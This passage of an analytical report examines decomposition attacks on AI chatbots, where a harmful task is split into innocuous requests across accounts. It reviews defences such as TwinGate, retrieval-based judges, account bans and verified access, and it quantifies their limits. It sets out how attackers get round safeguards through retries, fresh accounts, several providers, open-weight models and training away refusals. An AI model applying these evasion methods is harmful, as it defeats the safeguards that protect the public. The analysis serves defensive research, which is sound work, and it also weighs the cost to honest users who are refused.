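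*L*ᵢ = −(1 / |*P*(*i*)|) Σₚ log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) ]

Here *z*ᵢ is the embedding of part *i*, and *P*(*i*) is the set of other requests in the training batch that belong to the same harmful task. The sum over *p* covers that set, and the sum over *j* covers every other request in the batch. The product *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ is larger when the two embeddings are more alike, and τ controls how sharply differences in similarity count.

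Suppose the batch contains one related part and one harmless request, and τ is 1. If part *i* has a similarity of 0.9 to the related part and 0.1 to the harmless request, *L*ᵢ is about 0.37. If the similarities are swapped, *L*ᵢ is about 1.17. Training therefore draws the related parts together and pushes the harmless request away. It never draws harmless requests together, because grouping such varied requests tightly could bring some of them close to harmful ones.

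TwinGate first uses an ordinary embedding to check whether a request nearly repeats an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision, so that it doesn't block a harmless question just because many people ask it. Otherwise, it compares the request's aim-based embedding with those of all earlier requests and blocks the request if any is close enough. The first part of a new task normally gets through because there is nothing to match it with. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average.

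Sun and colleagues trained and tested TwinGate on 3.62 million requests, including the parts of about 8,700 harmful tasks and 250,000 harmless ones. The test used tasks absent from the training data, and TwinGate had to decide on each request as it arrived. It detected more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false positive rate below 0.2%. If a service received 100,000 harmless requests and ten harmful tasks a day, TwinGate would interrupt seven or eight of the tasks and block up to 200 harmless requests at those rates.

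A task counts as detected if TwinGate blocks any one of its parts, even though the user might reword that part and continue. The researchers therefore tested an automated attacker that could keep trying. The attacker's success rate fell from about 99% without TwinGate to about 9% with it, and reached at most 18% when the attacker adapted to the defence. Further attempts did not meaningfully help, because TwinGate stored the failed ones and could match later requests to them.

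Storage limits how far back TwinGate can search. One graphics processor held about 6 million requests, which would fill up in 100 minutes at the 1,000 requests per second in that test. Merging similar old requests let the method work well with storage for only a quarter of the traffic, but the processor would still cover less than seven hours. A company could use a larger database, but the equipment would cost more and users would have less privacy.

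The low false positive rate also depends on which harmless requests the test included. They came from general collections of instructions, while the harmful tasks came from safety benchmarks. Few of the harmless requests may have asked for the same things as the parts of the harmful tasks, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the defence would flag honest users who need those things.

### Retrieving related requests for a judge

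In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained embeddings to group requests by aim, but they leave the decision to a language model. Their method keeps a bank of earlier requests. For each new request, it retrieves the *K* earlier ones with the most similar embeddings, and the language model judges what task they would serve together. A person reviewing a decision could read the requests it was based on, which would be more informative than a similarity score.

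They tested this on a published collection of harmful and harmless split tasks, after rewording the requests. Given one retrieved request, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 49.5% of the requests from harmful tasks. Given five, it flagged 76.5%, and 91.2% of its flags were correct. It flagged 77.5% when given five genuine parts of the same task instead, so better retrieval would hardly have helped it catch more.

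The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are in the test. If half the test requests had been harmful, those results would imply a false positive rate of about 7%. On a service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same system would raise more than 900 false alarms for each harmful request it caught.

The test was also easier than live use in one respect, because the bank held all the other parts of a task, including those a real user would not yet have sent. In live use, a safeguard deciding on the first or second request would have fewer parts to retrieve.

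In another test, harmful tasks were harder to retrieve than harmless ones. The bank held 50,000 real user queries, plus requests that closely resembled the test requests but belonged to other tasks. The best match came from the right task for 88% to 96% of harmless requests, depending on the retrieval model, but for only 51% to 62% of harmful ones. Liao and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence.

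### When nothing connects the accounts

Bowen Sun, who led the work on TwinGate, also led the later study that derived the trade-off described earlier between blocking attacks and blocking honest requests. Sun and colleagues examine what any safeguard could achieve if the attacker's accounts cannot be linked. Their argument rests on three premises.

1. Honest users also ask for each part of the task, so a safeguard ought to allow each part if it sees nothing else.
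2. The attacker can send each part through an identity that the service cannot connect with the others.
3. The attacker combines the answers outside the service.

Suppose three new accounts each send the office chatbot one request: to read a spreadsheet, to sort names and to join columns. The accounts might belong to a florist, a caterer and a new employee, or all three might belong to one person, the guest of honour. The chatbot's records are identical in both cases, so a safeguard that uses only those records cannot distinguish between them.

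Simulations with the study's programming tasks show how much the safeguard's performance depends on this missing information. In every row of the table, the safeguard has perfect information about which piece each request provides.

| How the safeguard keeps its records | Tasks the attacker completes | Honest requests for the same pieces denied |
|---|---|---|
| A separate record for each account, with the attacker using new accounts | 100% | 0% |
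| One record for all users | 0% | 22.34% |
| A record for each person who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

No real service has the information needed for the last row. A service can come closer to that result if its honest users return under identities it recognises. If the caterer's firm asks to join columns every week from the same account, the chatbot can allow those requests and be stricter with a new account. When the simulated honest users were this recognisable, a safeguard could stop every single-attempt attack while denying about 0.80% of honest requests for the same pieces. When honest users also arrived under new identities, the share denied returned to the 17.54% given earlier.

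Even the favourable case assumes that the attacker tries each part only once. If an attempt passes with probability *r* and attempts are independent, the chance of obtaining a part within *R* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᴿ

With a 10% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 90% chance of success after 22 attempts, because 0.9²² is about 0.098. If a task needs three such parts, 22 attempts at each give about a 73% chance of completing it, and 32 attempts at each give a 90% chance. As long as every part has some chance of passing, the chance of completing the task approaches 100% as the attempts increase. The defender can prevent this only by reducing the chance for at least one necessary part to zero, which also blocks every honest user who looks the same as the attacker.

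Assuming a 10% chance of getting through favours the defender, because the service would have to deny 90% of the honest requests that look the same. If it denied only 1% of them, the attacker's first attempt would get through about 99% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also calculate the best that a defender can do when both attackers and honest users try again after a block. The attacker's success rate is then at least

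max{0, 1 − β / (*d* × [*R* − (*R* − 1)β])}

where β is the share of honest requests for the relevant pieces that the service denies, and *d* is the share that it would have to deny to stop every single-attempt attack. In the favourable case *d* is about 0.8%. If the service may deny 1%, the attacker fails with one attempt per part, but succeeds about 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

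Much of this increase arises because the formula counts every refusal of an honest user. If a blocked user tries again and is refused again, the second refusal also uses up part of the 1% allowance. If the company instead counted each honest user once, and only when all of that user's attempts failed, the attacker's success rate would not depend on the number of attempts. The company could then keep its protection by always refusing the same small group of honest users, who would have no way to get the help they need.

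TwinGate's own tests seem to contradict the conclusion about retries, since the automated attacker gained nothing from extra attempts. The independence formula assumes that the service is in the same state for every attempt, whereas TwinGate stores failed attempts and becomes stricter. But a stored attempt would also make TwinGate more likely to block an honest user who asks for the same thing, and its original tests may have included few such users.

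The later study compared ten safeguards, counting a baseline that blocked nothing, and required each to deny at most 1% of honest requests for pieces an attacker would also request, and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. When the harmful tasks were of kinds new to the safeguards and many honest users wanted the same pieces, every safeguard within these limits let through at least 99% of the tasks on the first attempt and all of them by the second. TwinGate blocked nothing at the setting chosen for it, perhaps partly because it had been trained on other kinds of harm.

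These results depend on strict limits and on how many honest users want the same pieces. With a limit of 10% instead of 1%, the best safeguard still let through about 60% of the unfamiliar tasks on the first attempt. With only one honest request for each attacker request, the best safeguard within the original limits let through about 40% on the first attempt and 84% within five attempts. Linking may therefore work somewhat better for unusual pieces of code that few programmers need.

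The safeguards mostly failed because they could not identify who would combine the answers. Five of the eight scoring methods did separate requests for the relevant pieces from unrelated ones, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. Several also seemed to distinguish the attacker's requests from honest ones for the same piece, but Sun and colleagues noticed that the honest requests all began with the same phrase. Once they deleted it, all eight methods scored between 0.49 and 0.54, close to guessing. The tasks and honest requests were synthetic, so the study cannot show how often real attackers avoid having their requests linked.

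### Bans, verified access and shared intelligence

Information about users' identities can make the second premise false. Anthropic identified and banned accounts involved in the 2025 espionage campaign, and OpenAI acts against accounts that its monitors flag repeatedly. A banned user can open another account, but Brown and colleagues argue in the BSD paper that this takes effort and may require a new payment method. A burst of new accounts can also look suspicious.

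How well a ban works depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of passing and every blocked attempt leads to a ban. An attacker would lose nine accounts on average before obtaining one part, and 27 before obtaining three. Replacing them is easy if registration requires only an email address, but much harder if each account needs a different verified payment card. Banning users after one blocked request would also lock out honest users whose requests look identical, so a provider needs stronger evidence before it bans anyone.

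A provider can also reserve sensitive capabilities for people whose identity and work it has checked. A credential issued after that check would be reliable evidence of permission, unlike a user's own claim. Talos found attackers succeeding with unsupported claims of permission, while Campbell and colleagues found that models refused genuine defenders more often when the defenders said they were authorised.

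Verified access helps less with split tasks, because most of the parts, such as sorting a list, are not sensitive enough to justify an identity check. The check would have to apply to a necessary part that few honest users want, such as joining columns in the earlier example. Instead of refusing all 200 people who asked about it, the chatbot could ask them to sign in with a staff account. This would take most of them a minute, but the guest of honour would have to reveal who she was. She might still get through if she were also on the staff, or if a colleague lent her an account.

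Sun and colleagues suggest using other evidence, including reputation and privacy-preserving credentials. They also suggest limiting what users can do with an answer, for instance by running generated code in a restricted environment. This would not help if the service gives users the code, as a coding assistant normally does.

An attacker can also split a task among chatbots from different companies, so that no company has the whole record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published reports on how people misuse their models, which can help others recognise similar campaigns. These reports usually appear after the harm and describe methods in general terms. To match individual requests as they arrive, the companies would have to share information about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

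### What linking costs honest users

A safeguard that compares conversations has to search the stored records of people nobody suspects. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention and access to the records among the unsolved problems. TwinGate does not use account names, but the text of a request can identify its sender, for example when it contains a company's unpublished code.

A system that combines strangers' requests could also assemble a plan that none of them had in mind. If the florist asks about table decorations and the caterer asks how to sort guests by meal, the system might block whoever wrote last. Neither could explain the misunderstanding without learning about the other's request. Identity checks avoid this problem but exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to remain anonymous.

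People doing legitimate security work would probably bear much of this burden. A team of students defending a network may send many similar requests about attacks from separate accounts within a few hours, which is the pattern a clustering monitor is designed to detect. When Brown and colleagues tested such a monitor, they counted competition exercises as forbidden, though they note that they did this for convenience and do not claim models should refuse them. A real service would have to distinguish a competition team from an attacker even though their requests might be the same. Registering the team in advance would be more reliable than using a monitor to infer the team's purpose.

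### Models outside any provider's control

Linking requests does not stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no provider has a record of the requests. Talos describes one person who switched from a model with safeguards to a version without them, which completed the task.

The BSD biology questions roughly measure how much a guarded model helps someone who already has a capable open model. The table shows the share of questions that three open models answered correctly, alone and with GPT-5 answering the parts.

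| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 |

Llama's large gain is misleading, because its low score alone was partly due to refusals, which an attacker could remove with further training. Qwen3's result should also be read with caution, because a Qwen3 model was one of the three used to decide the correct answers by agreement. The gains are still mostly smaller than the roughly 26 points that GPT-5 added for the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. If an open model can already answer a question, even a perfect record of requests to GPT-5 would prevent very little.

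Guarded models are still useful to attackers for harder work. In the 2026 results on capability laundering, GPT-5.5 helped local models complete security tasks they had failed alone. Brown and colleagues add that a provider's service can help even an attacker who has the same model at home, because the provider runs it on faster machines and connects it to better tools. In their example, a home computer produces one token per second and the provider's hardware produces a hundred, so a day's work on the service would take more than three months at home.
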